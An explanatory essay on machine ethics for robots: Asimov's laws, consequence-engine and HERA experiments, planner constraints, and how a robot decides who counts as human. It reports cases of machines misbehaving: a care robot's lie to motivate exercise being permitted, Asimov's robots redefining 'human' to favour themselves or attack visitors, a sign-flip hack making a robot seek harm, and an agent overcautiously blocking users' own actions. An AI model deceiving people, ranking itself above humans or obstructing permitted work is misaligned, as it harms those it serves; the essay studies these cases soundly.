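# Ethical rules for robots in open settings: who counts as human, and whose interests come first

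## What does it mean to give a robot ethical rules, and what changes outside the laboratory?

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines choose their actions on ethical grounds. It differs from most ethical writing about technology, which concerns the people who build and use it. Machine ethics deals with situations where a robot has several possible actions, some of which would hurt somebody, and no person is controlling it. Mitchell Waldrop used the name in a 1987 magazine article, and a small research field of computer scientists and philosophers formed around it in the mid-2000s.

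In the rule-based approach, people state rules in advance, such as "do not harm a human being", and the robot may take only the actions those rules permit. The rules may be program code, formulas of logic, or plain sentences that an AI model reads before the robot acts (a "robot constitution"). *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines, from working prototypes to detailed designs. Most of the designers had worked "top-down", translating existing human ethical knowledge into something a machine could compute.

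In outline, such a robot repeats the same series of steps. Its sensors and recognition software produce a description of the scene (person ahead, two metres, walking). A planner lists the available actions, and a model predicts the result of each. The program then rejects every action whose predicted result breaks a rule, and the robot carries out whichever remaining action best serves its task. The ethical rules are applied only when actions are rejected, and that step depends on the earlier description and predictions. If the recognition software has classified a person as furniture, the program doesn't apply the rule about persons to them.

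The main alternative to writing rules is to have the machine learn from examples. People label many cases as acceptable or unacceptable, and a learning program (nowadays usually a neural network) adjusts itself until it reproduces the labels. Engineers then run it on new cases. This helps because some things are easier to show than to state, such as how to hand a cup to someone with a tremor. The risk, as Tolmeijer and colleagues note, is that the machine learns the wrong rule, or fails on cases unlike any in its training data. By contrast, people can read a written rule and predict what follows from it, though programmers may have lost or distorted something when they turned human knowledge into code. A little under a quarter of the surveyed machines combined the two methods. Even a robot with hand-written rules generally also relies on a learned program to pick out people in a camera image.

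A robot can also be safe without having any ethical rules. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor called a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers had an ethical concern, typically safety, and built in a fixed response to address it. His examples include a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are near the ground. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, applies them to many kinds of situation, and can work out a reasonable answer when two principles conflict. Moor's other two kinds are the least and most demanding. Ethical impact agents merely have good or bad effects, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Full ethical agents have the abilities of explicit agents and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

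In practice, a robot is an explicit ethical agent if an engineer can point to the place in its program that holds a moral premise, and the robot's choice depends on that premise. A factory arm that halts when somebody opens the gate of its cage is an implicit agent, because its circuit contains a condition about the gate but no premise about people. Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, since full agents were too much to hope for and stopping at implicit ones meant being "content with too little".

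### The parts of a rule

The best-known ethical rules for robots come from fiction. Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the short story "Runaround" in 1942. Slightly shortened, they run:

1. A robot may not injure a human being; nor may it, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey the orders people give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so far as the First and Second Laws allow.

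Moor judged the Laws inadequate as a system of ethics, and few people would defend them as one. They are more useful as an example to analyze, because the First Law shows what anyone writing a protective rule has to decide.

The Law protects only "a human being", not dogs or furniture. The robot therefore needs a way to sort whatever its sensors detect into humans and non-humans, and the Law doesn't provide one.

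If a rule forbids a robot to injure people, its writer has to decide what counts as an injury, for example whether a bruise or a bad fright does. The writer also has to decide how likely an injury must be before the rule forbids an action, because the word "injure" sets no threshold. Almost anything a robot does near people carries some small chance of hurting them, so a rule against every such chance would leave the robot unable to act.

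The clause about inaction also requires a great deal of the robot. Moor points out that robots might have to roam the world looking for harm to prevent, and that a robot assistant might block many of its owner's plans because they involved some risk. Asimov recognized this problem himself. In "Little Lost Robot", people work for short periods in radiation that is harmless to them at that dose but ruins a robot's brain, and the robots keep destroying themselves in needless rescues. The manufacturer therefore makes some robots without the clause, but such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it.

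The First Law departs furthest from ordinary morality in having no exceptions. Nobody objects when a nurse does a patient a small injury by giving an injection, but the First Law would forbid it. An exception could be added, but Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that if a machine is to follow its rules strictly, every exception means amending the rule, and the rule becomes extremely long. A short rule at the wrong level of detail is no better, because the machine cannot interpret it.

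The laws are also ranked. The Second and Third Laws give way to the First, so a robot must put a person's safety ahead of an order. The ranking does not resolve conflicts within the First Law, as when the robot can reach only one of two people in danger, or can protect one person only by hurting another. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, any ranking of rules also assumes that somebody has identified all the relevant rules before the robot starts work.

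### What a controlled setting supplies

In a controlled setting, the designers have listed the people, objects, actions and harms the robot can encounter, while in an open setting it can encounter people, objects and conflicts that nobody listed. The difference is a matter of degree. A warehouse with trained staff is more controlled than a hospital corridor, which is more controlled than a street.

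In a laboratory, the designers specify what the rule leaves open. They decide which object in the test arena counts as the human and what danger it faces. They give the robot a fixed list of actions, such as left, right and stop, so a program can check every one. They usually test one value at a time, normally bodily safety, so the program doesn't have to weigh it against anything else.

Under these conditions, safety becomes a mathematical problem of a kind engineers are good at. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical formulation, which describes the robot and its surroundings as a physical state, marks some states as unsafe, and keeps the system from entering them. In an invented example, a wheeled robot moves at speed *v* towards a person at distance *d*, and its brakes slow it at rate *a*. It needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop,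 so the unsafe states are those where *d* is no greater than *v*²/2*a*. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the limit is half a metre. A controller that always brakes before that point will never hit a person who is standing still.

If the person is instead a child running towards the robot at 3 metres per second, the child covers 3 metres in the one second the robot takes to stop, so the limit grows from 0.5 to 3.5 metres. The designer can include that case too, but only if they anticipated it.

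A robot outside the laboratory has none of this help. Nobody has marked the people in advance, and they include visitors, toddlers and somebody asleep on a bench. Once a robot has hands and takes instructions in ordinary language, its possible actions are also too many to list. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot told to clean the kitchen, where the person asking assumes it will not mix bleach with ammonia, although pouring either one alone may be fine.

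Outside the laboratory, distance and speed are also no longer enough to identify every danger. Sinha and colleagues mention serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and leaving a blanket on a space heater. Recognizing these dangers requires knowing, for example, that infants can choke and that heaters get hot. They conclude that writing out all such constraints in advance "is infeasible".

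More than one value is usually at stake. A camera that could help a robot notice a fall in a bathroom also films whoever is in there. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020.

Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that true dilemmas are rare in ordinary life, and that laypeople and experts largely agree on how to behave in most everyday matters. That seems right about the blueberry, where everyone agrees that the infant should not choke and the only problem is that nobody wrote the rule down. The argument helps much less when safety, privacy and a person's own wishes conflict, because even a complete list of hazards would not settle what the robot should do.

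Moor thought computers' lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to giving robots ethical rules, since computers did best in "well-defined domains". The objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2009, because AI models trained on text and images have a good deal of everyday knowledge. Sinha and colleagues describe systems that use this knowledge to intervene on a robot's candidate actions before it carries them out.

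### Robots among the public

Most robots still work in fairly controlled places. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) reports a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories. Professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing, are fewer, but shipments rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000. The federation's fuller announcement, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), counts 117,500 of these as transport and logistics machines, with hospitality and cleaning robots the next largest groups. It also counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, most of them for specialised uses and often operated remotely by a person. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of around 82,000 humanoids for 2026, though that figure may include smaller models that the federation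 left out.

Driverless taxis have gone much further into public space. Alphabet's Waymo had opened its service in 14 US cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data show that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's remote staff still helped a car about once every 200 miles.

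On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on 5 November and another had tried to pass police holding back traffic the next day. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May over the same problem and filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles.

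The designers had included road works in their list. The failure seems to have come either before any rule applied, when the car had to recognise road works in one of their many layouts, or in the response that should have followed. Hubbard finds that reported collisions in California nonetheless fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters, while the miles driven rose by 18%. So a robot can become safer on average and still fail in a kind of case its makers thought they had fixed.

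Robots in care homes are further off. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life in five to ten years. They imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids fetch coffee, fresh sheets and water for the residents' pills. They point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day.

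Suppose one of those robots is coming down a corridor at ten in the morning, carrying two mugs of hot coffee and the heart tablets a resident should take now. To its left, a man in his eighties who is unsteady on his feet is getting up from an armchair. He has told the robot twice today to leave him alone. Ahead, a visitor's child of about four runs round the corner, looking back over her shoulder. To the right, beside the laundry trolley, a blanket on the floor is covering something. It may be a heap of pillows, or it may be the woman from room 12, who sometimes lies down wherever she is when she gets tired.

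The child is five metres away. At the speeds in the braking example, the robot must start braking in less than half a second to have stopped by the time they meet. Even if it stops in time, she may run into the tray. It could swerve right, towards the blanket. It could put the coffee on the floor, within reach of a four-year-old, and take the elbow of a man who has said he does not want that. Or it could call a nurse, who is two minutes away, and delay the tablets.

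## What happened when researchers built robots that follow ethical rules?

One of the earliest tests of an ethical rule on a real robot involved a robot, a hole in the ground, and one person heading for the hole, a much simpler scene than the care-home corridor. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave their robot a "consequence engine", a program that simulates the results of each possible action so that the robot can compare them before it moves.

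### The consequence engine

The robots were e-pucks, small wheeled machines. Robot A (for Asimov) had the engine, and robot H stood in for the human. H could steer round obstacles but could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square on the arena floor that existed only in the software. A motion-tracking system followed both robots and sent A their positions.

Twice a second, the engine went through the same steps:

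1. It copied the current positions and headings of both robots into a simulator.
2. For each of about 30 possible next moves by A, it simulated the following ten seconds, assuming that H would carry on in a straight line.
3. It scored each predicted result for A and for H, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. It applied an ethical rule to the scores and passed the outcome to A's ordinary controller.

The figure of 30 came from the available computing time. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 futures of ten seconds each.

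Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with just four actions:

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Low-speed collision |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest score for the human. Here the human's scores differ, so the robot has to move ahead and to the right and risk a collision it would normally avoid. This resembles Asimov's First Law, including the clause about inaction.

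If every action left the human at 10, the robot would treat the actions as "equally safe" and look after itself, even though the human was doomed. A person in that position might shout, but shouting was not on the robot's list of actions.

### Rescuing one, and failing to rescue two

On its own, A avoided the hole every time. With H in the arena, A cut across H's path in every run, and H's obstacle avoidance turned H away from the hole. A then went on to its own destination.

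The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, and started both stand-ins at the same distance from the hole. Winfield reports in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) that robot A rescued one of the two in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14.

A had enough time to save one of the two robots, but it failed 14 times. On the videos, it starts towards one robot, turns towards the other, and reaches neither, which Winfield calls dithering.

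Each decision followed the rule, but A decided again every half-second, and the engine kept no record of its previous choice. When two robots were in equal danger at equal distances, the engine did not favour the one A was already driving towards, so a slight difference in position or timing could reverse the choice.

Suppose, for illustration, that A can reach either robot in three seconds and both will fall in after four. If A drives towards H for half a second and then back for half a second, it is where it started and has used up its one spare second. Another false start would lose both robots. A perfect simulation would presumably end the switching once A could reach only one robot. On the real machines, however, the scoring favoured moving towards any robot in danger.

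Winfield and colleagues attributed the successful runs to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and A set off early enough to reach it.

An obvious fix is to make the robot stick to its first choice. Winfield, Blum and Liu dismissed this as "just as bad" in their 2015 talk, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*. That seems too harsh for this experiment, since a robot that kept to its first target would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 failed runs. But it would also keep chasing H after H had turned away by itself, and its choice of H over H2 would still depend on which danger the engine detected first.

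An engineer could let the robot switch targets only when the other one is better by some margin. That would stop most of the dithering, but the robot would still have no basis for choosing when the two cases are equal. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought it should rest on ethical grounds rather than engineering ones.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine in a simulated world of 25 squares and examined it with a model checker, a program that checks every sequence of events the software allows. They proved that if the robot detected a human in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human never fell into the hole. They could not prove that no human would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human.

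The proof also succeeded partly by accident. Whenever both humans were in danger at once, the hole blocked the robot's way to one of them, so it never had to choose between them. The rule would not have helped it choose. Under this version, the robot added up the harm to all humans, kept the actions with the lowest total, and only then considered harm to robots, so losing either human gave the same total.

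### Asimov's laws on a humanoid

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, tested all three of Asimov's laws on Nao humanoid robots. A blue Nao ran the ethical program, and a red one played the human. The arena held two small tables, and the researchers designated one or the other as dangerous.

About once a second, the program worked out which table the red robot was facing and assumed it would walk straight there. It then simulated up to five destinations for the blue robot: the two tables and three points along the red robot's path. It scored the result for each robot by its final distance *d*, in metres, from the dangerous table:

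*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

At one metre from the table *q* is almost 1, at 25 centimetres it is 0.5, and at the table it is about 0.08. The program treated the human as in danger when *q* was 0.75 or lower, which means within about 36 centimetres of the table. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the two constants in the formula arbitrarily and found that other values gave similar behaviour.

The program applied the laws when it combined the scores. If the human was safe and had given no order, it added the two robots' scores together. Otherwise, it counted only the human's score. It overrode the blue robot's current destination only if the scores of the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

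Each of the four experiments tested one part of the ranking:

- **Self-preservation.** The blue robot started towards the dangerous table, and the program sent it to the safe one.
- **Obedience.** The human ordered it to the dangerous table, and it went.
- **Human safety.** The human walked towards danger, and the blue robot blocked the way, ending up closer to the danger than the human did.
- **Human safety against obedience.** The human ordered the blue robot to one table while walking towards danger at the other. The robot stopped the human first and then carried out the order.

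In the obedience experiment, the robot obeyed because the ethical program did not intervene. Once the robot had an order, the program counted only the human's score. The human was standing still, so every option scored the same and the program did not override the order. The program therefore could not distinguish an order with a purpose from a pointless order to walk into danger.

Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second human, made both tables dangerous, and ran the same software. They thought it reasonable to save whoever was closest to danger and then try to save the other. But the robot unexpectedly went for the slower human, who was further from danger. The program chose the single action with the best total score, and the score did not account for whom the robot might still save afterwards. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) identifies this as a general limit of such designs, which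 evaluate individual actions or short plans rather than behaviour over a longer period.

The researchers also made the red robot easier to intercept by slowing it to 3 centimetres per second, against the blue robot's 8. The child in the care-home corridor runs a hundred times faster than the red robot. Both consequence engines dealt only with physical safety, which can be assessed by simulating movements. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that such simulations would not reveal a threat to somebody's free choice, or to privacy within a family.

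### A planner with a list of things to leave alone

Twenty years before the e-puck experiments, Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994) considered how planners could cause harm. Planners are programs that search for a series of actions leading to a goal. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent told to free up disk space does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

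The researchers had users list conditions that the agent should respect, rather than trying to define harm in general. Each condition takes one of two forms. For a condition *C* that holds at the start, a plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if *C* still holds after every step. It satisfies *restore(C)* if *C* holds after the last step, unless the user's goal requires *C* to be false. For example, an agent might decompress files to search them, then have to compress them again to satisfy a *restore* condition. The *dont-disturb* conditions override the user's orders, and the orders override the *restore* conditions.

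Suppose the user has said that every file must either stay on the disk or have a copy on tape, and the planner is about to add the step "delete paper.tex". It checks each effect of that step against each condition and finds a violation. It then has four possible responses:

- If the effect was already true at the start, the planner can ignore it.
- If the effect follows only in certain circumstances, the planner can prevent those circumstances.
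- It can add a step that makes the effect acceptable.
- It can reject the action and look for another.

The file does exist, and deleting it always removes it, so the planner must either copy it to tape first or leave it alone.

This check is quick, and the conditions cannot contradict one another, because each forbids only new damage. But anything the user forgets to list is unprotected. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings, that nobody else changes them, and that every action has a predictable result. All three assumptions fail when, for example, a four-year-old runs round a corner.

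Weld and Etzioni left the First Law's clause about inaction mostly unsolved. The same conditions could in principle apply to other people's actions, in which case the agent would try to stop somebody from deleting their own files. They expected users to find this "extremely annoying". Like Moor, they also worried that the agent would go looking for dangers and do less useful work.

### HERA and its hand-written causes

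*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", a software library that separates the facts of a case from the moral principle applied to it. A person writes a causal model of the situation that lists the possible actions, what each one causes, what the robot intends, and a number for how good or bad each result is. The program then checks the actions against a moral principle the user chooses.

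One of their cases is a care robot whose goal is to get an elderly man, Mr. Smith, to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. In the model, the lie causes a false belief (−1), the belief motivates him to exercise, and exercise makes him healthy (+5). Without the lie, he stays unhealthy (−5).

A utilitarian principle, which adds up the numbers, permits the lie because lying totals 4 and honesty −5. The principle of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect but never as a means, forbids the lie because the false belief is the means of getting Mr. Smith to exercise. A third principle rejects an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, and it permits both lying and honesty.

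Lindner and colleagues see this disagreement as useful, since a robot could take it as a signal to hesitate and ask somebody. But all three verdicts depend on a chain of causes that the programmer simply asserted, and the model doesn't cover what happens if Mr. Smith finds out.

A model can produce an absurd result even when each line of it looks right. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home running a new version of HERA with the principle of double effect. They gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity. In a fire at night, the house should have switched on the lights and told everyone to leave, for a total of +9. Instead, it ruled out evacuation. People needed the lights to get out, so a bad result (lights on) was the means to a good one (safety), which the principle forbids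 whatever the total.

The programmers had missed this, and at first they couldn't agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to read and approve a model. They recommend also testing the finished system on scenarios with a known right answer, such as a house on fire.

HERA's designers acknowledged that having to write its models by hand was a limitation, and took a step towards relaxing it. In a deliberately silly example, a robot is unsure whether people value cake or killing, and gives each possibility even odds. After one person praises a cake and another condemns a killing, the robot is 80% confident that the utilitarian principle permits baking. However, the robot updates only its estimates of value. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, notes that it cannot revise its causal model when circumstances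 change.

The 2017 models did not represent the people affected. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) added them to implement Kant's requirement never to treat a person merely as a means. The modeller lists the "moral patients" and marks whom each result helps or harms. The program forbids any action that treats someone on the list as a means without also aiming at that person's good.

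If someone is missing from the list, the program cannot rule out any action because of its effect on them. If the modeller of the care-home corridor mistook the blanket for a heap of pillows, the program would permit the robot to drive over it.

### What the designers supplied

In all these systems, people had settled the hard parts of the First Law before the program ran:

| System | Who was human | Where the danger lay | What counted as harm |
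| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheeled robots (Winfield and colleagues) | One or two other robots, tracked from outside | A square on a pre-programmed map | Falling in (10) or colliding (4) |
| Humanoids (Vanderelst and Winfield) | The red robot, wearing a tracking helmet | Whichever table the researchers chose | Ending up within about 36 cm of that table |
| Planner (Weld and Etzioni) | Nobody; people only gave orders and conditions | Any effect that broke a listed condition | The loss of a listed condition |
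| HERA (Lindner and colleagues; Lindner and Bentzen) | Nobody in 2017; a typed list of names in 2018 | The causal links the modeller wrote | A negative number, or a minus sign beside a name |

That was reasonable for first experiments, which were meant to test whether a robot could act on such a rule at all, but it limits what we can learn from them about open settings. Robot A, for instance, could not respond to changes in its surroundings because its map was fixed.

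### Winfield's later doubts

Winfield has since become much less sure that anyone should build such robots. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he described a further experiment in which Vanderelst reversed the sign of a single value in the humanoid's program. The change turned a robot that sought the best outcome for the human into one that sought the worst. Winfield worried that a dishonest manufacturer or a careless user could make such a change, but he worried most that hackers could make it to a whole fleet of driverless cars. Any robot can be hacked, but he thought that concentrating its behaviour in a few explicit rules made an attacker's job easier.

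Winfield returned to the subject in a June 2025 talk, published that July as *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025). He presented the e-puck and Nao experiments again and said that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use, nor likely to be for some years. He considered ethics for the people who make robots a much more pressing concern. His own recent work addresses that concern, and in Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026) he discusses new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics.

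## Who counts as a human, and how can a robot tell?

None of the robots in those experiments had to work out who was human, because a tracking helmet or a typed name had already identified the humans. Outside the laboratory, a robot with a rule against harming human beings needs a definition of "human being" and a way to tell whether whatever is in front of it meets that definition, both of which the researchers supplied in the experiments.

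Deciding who counts as human and recognizing a human are separate problems, and either can arise without the other. A hospital robot may have full information about a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working, and its designers may still not know whether the rule should cover him. In the care-home corridor, nobody doubts that the woman from room 12 is human, but the robot may not recognize her because it can see only a blanket.

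### The edges of a word

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". One of his examples is a creature that looks, talks and behaves like a man but is only a hand's span tall. The way we learned to use the word "man" doesn't settle whether this creature is one, because nobody who taught us the word had such a creature in mind.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which he thought more exact rules could remove. "Heap" is vague because people run into borderline heaps all the time, but anyone who needs precision can stipulate that a heap has at least fifty grains. "Man" causes no such trouble in daily use, but it has open texture because a case can still turn up that none of our stipulations covers, however many we add.

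The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. In an article of 1958 he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly forbids cars, but what about bicycles, roller skates or a toy car? Hart called the clear cases the core of the word and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, he argued, somebody has to decide with the aims of the rule in mind, because the word alone doesn't decide. (Whether any rule can fix its own application is a larger dispute, which comes later.)

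A park keeper can wait until a toddler arrives in a pedal car to decide whether a ban on vehicles covers it. A robot's program returns an answer for whatever the sensors pick up, so its designers have in effect decided the doubtful cases in advance, perhaps without noticing. Even if nobody wrote a definition of "human", a recognition program trained on labelled photographs classifies doubtful cases one way or the other, depending on which photographs the engineers used.

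Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, replied to Hart in the same year with a case from the core. Suppose some veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that we need to know a rule's purpose even to apply its clear words.

The term "human being" appears in robot rules with different purposes. A newborn counts as a human being under a rule against running people over, but not under a rule about obeying people's orders. Designers may be making their job harder than necessary by looking for one definition that fits every rule.

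### Three definitions and four hard cases

A designer who does want a single definition has three obvious candidates. The robot could protect every living member of the human species, every being with certain mental capacities, or everyone the law regards as a person. The table applies these definitions to four cases, with separate rows for the two mental capacities that philosophers have discussed most.

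| Who the rule protects | Embryo | Brain-dead patient on a ventilator | Corpse | Infant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living members of the species | Yes | Yes, if a working body is enough for life | No | Yes |
| Beings that can reason | No | No | No | No |
| Beings that can feel | No, at an early stage | No | No | Yes |
| Legal persons | Usually no | Usually no | No | Yes |

The species definition correctly includes infants, but it gives odd results for embryos. If a fertility clinic were on fire and a robot could save either a child or a tray of a hundred frozen embryos, a robot that counted members of the species would save the embryos. People disagree deeply about what we owe to embryos, but hardly anyone would leave the child behind to save them.

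Brain death is also a problem for the species definition. On a ventilator, the patient's heart beats and wounds can heal, so the human organism still seems to be biologically alive. But the law in most countries treats the patient as dead, and surgeons may remove organs for transplant with consent. A surgical robot using the species definition would have to refuse to help remove them. If its designers had defined the species by DNA alone, the robot would also have to protect corpses and arguably hair clippings.

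The ability to reason is the worst of the candidate criteria for who counts as human, because it excludes infants. It also excludes people with advanced dementia, who are among those a care-home robot most needs to protect.

The capacity to feel is a better criterion. It covers infants and, in most people's view, rightly leaves out brain-dead patients. But it also covers dogs and mice, which makes it a poor definition of "human", though their capacity to feel may be a good reason to give robots a rule about animals.

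A patient under general anaesthetic also feels nothing, so the definition has to include beings that will be able to feel later. That change brings the embryo back in. The designer can exclude it again by requiring that the being has felt something before, but by then the definition is a series of fixes, each made to fit an answer the designer already had.

Legal personhood comes closest to common opinion, since legislators and judges share most of that opinion. Its weakness is that it varies from place to place. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead because her brain had stopped functioning. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to that standard, and she was legally alive there until 2018. A robot nurse that followed the legal definition would have had to treat her as dead in California and alive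 in New Jersey. The legal status of embryos also varies by place. In 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's law on wrongful death.

The law also counts companies as persons, although a designer can easily exclude those. More seriously, legislators have often been wrong about who counts as a person. For much of American history the law treated enslaved people as property, and a robot that took its definition from the law would have done the same.

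All the definitions exclude corpses. That is correct for a rule about injury or rescue, because nobody can injure or save a dead person. But if the rule about humans is the only thing that stops a hospital robot from driving over a body, excluding corpses would allow the robot to do so, which almost everyone would find appalling.

It is probably sensible to follow Fuller's point and give each rule its own list of who counts as human. A rule against driving over people can cover corpses and brain-dead patients with almost no downside, but a rule about whom to rescue first has to be narrower. A delivery robot on a pavement will never have to decide about an embryo, while a hospital robot might meet all four cases in a week.

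### Asimov's robots and their humans

In several of Asimov's stories, robots follow his Laws exactly, but problems arise from how they define "human". In his later novels, robot owners on the planet Solaria have told their robots that only people with a Solarian accent are human, so the robots can attack visitors without breaking the First Law.

An accent is easy to detect, and on Solaria it would have picked out the right people as long as no outsiders came. The test worked in a controlled setting but failed when the setting opened. Asimov used a cruder version in a novel for young readers, *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*. The people of Sirius have bred themselves to be uniformly tall, so a robot's master can persuade it that a much shorter man, nicknamed Bigman, isn't human.

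The robots of "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) go wrong in a more interesting way. The manufacturer wants to sell robots on Earth, where they will meet children, fools and criminals, and the Laws as written require them to obey everybody. (Whose orders should prevail is a question for later.) It therefore builds two robots, George Nine and George Ten, to work out which humans deserve obedience. They reason roughly as follows:

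1. A robot should prefer the orders of educated, principled and rational people to those of ignorant, immoral and irrational ones.
2. Bodily differences, such as skin colour or a disability, are irrelevant to that choice.
3. The two Georges are more rational and principled than anyone else, and they differ from other people only in their bodies.
4. So the Georges are the human beings who matter most under the Laws.

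Each of the first two steps looks reasonable, and we would want a robot to hold the second as a principle. Together with the third, they turn rules that protect people from robots into rules that put robots first. The designers had replaced a question about what somebody is with one about merit, a standard by which the Georges ranked high.

### Is species the wrong test?

Two years later, Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" had the opposite sympathies. Its hero, Andrew, is a household robot who earns money carving wood and wins his freedom in court. He still has to follow the Three Laws, so when bullies order him to take himself apart, he must obey, and he cannot defend himself in case he hurts them. In the end he arranges for his brain to decay so that people will accept him as a man before he dies.

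In her 2005 conference paper *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson uses the robot Andrew to argue that species is the wrong test for moral standing. A being has moral standing if its interests count when we decide what is right. Anderson starts from Peter Singer's idea of speciesism, a bias in favour of one's own species. To show that preferring humans is more than bias, we would have to name some characteristic that humans have and other beings lack.

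Anderson goes through the characteristics philosophers have proposed. Jeremy Bentham thought that what matters is whether a being can suffer, and pointed out that a grown horse or dog reasons better than a month-old infant. Immanuel Kant required self-consciousness, which very young children lack and great apes seem to have. Michael Tooley argued that a being can have a right only if it can have an interest that the right would further, so a being that cannot want to go on living has no right to life. Tibor Machan reserved rights for moral agents, who can be expected to behave morally, but small children cannot meet that condition either.

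Mary Anne Warren combined several such tests into a list of six marks of a person: sentience, emotion, reason, the ability to communicate about indefinitely many topics, self-awareness and moral agency. She held that some genetic humans are not persons and that members of other species might be.

None of these tests picks out all humans and only humans, and Andrew passes most or all of them. Anderson concludes that favoring our own species is unjustified and that it was wrong to bind Andrew by the Three Laws.

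Anderson also argues that rules letting people abuse a humanlike robot are bad even if the robot feels nothing and has no moral standing. She draws on Kant, who thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people. Her argument depends on a similar claim about human psychology, and her evidence for it comes from the short story, where the bullies who torment Andrew go on to insult the man who rescues him.

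Anderson's main argument is stronger. If it works, being human is not *necessary* for moral standing, since Andrew has standing without being human. But a rule such as "do not harm a human being" requires only that being human is *sufficient*, which her argument leaves open. A designer can accept everything she says about Andrew and still build a robot that protects every living human. Other rules can protect dogs, and perhaps one day machines like Andrew.

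Keeping the species test in that limited role makes practical sense because a robot can usually detect a human body, while nobody knows how to build a sensor for self-consciousness. Anderson concedes that every characteristic on her list would be hard to establish in a machine, because sceptics could always say that somebody had programmed it to behave that way. She therefore recommends starting with programs that only give people ethical advice, since such a program doesn't have to determine whether its own interests count.

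The species test also tends to err by protecting too much, as with embryos and brain-dead patients, whereas a test of reason would leave infants and people with dementia unprotected. The species test gives a robot much less to argue about, since George Ten could not have concluded that he belonged to the human species.

Some philosophers also defend the preference for humans on principle. In "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams argued that "he's a human being" is already a reason for us to help somebody, and that it doesn't need to rest on some further property that humans have. Critics answer that people have said much the same about race. A robot's designers don't need to settle this dispute, as long as they don't assume that the robot may freely harm anything that isn't human.

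### How sure does a robot have to be?

In *The Naked Sun*, Asimov's detective Elijah Baley notices a gap in the First Law. A robot can poison somebody if it doesn't know that the powder is poison, so Baley rewords the Law to forbid only what the robot knows will harm a human. He also imagines an armed spaceship with a robot brain and no crew. Such a ship might assume that all other ships are empty too, and destroy them without knowingly breaking the Law.

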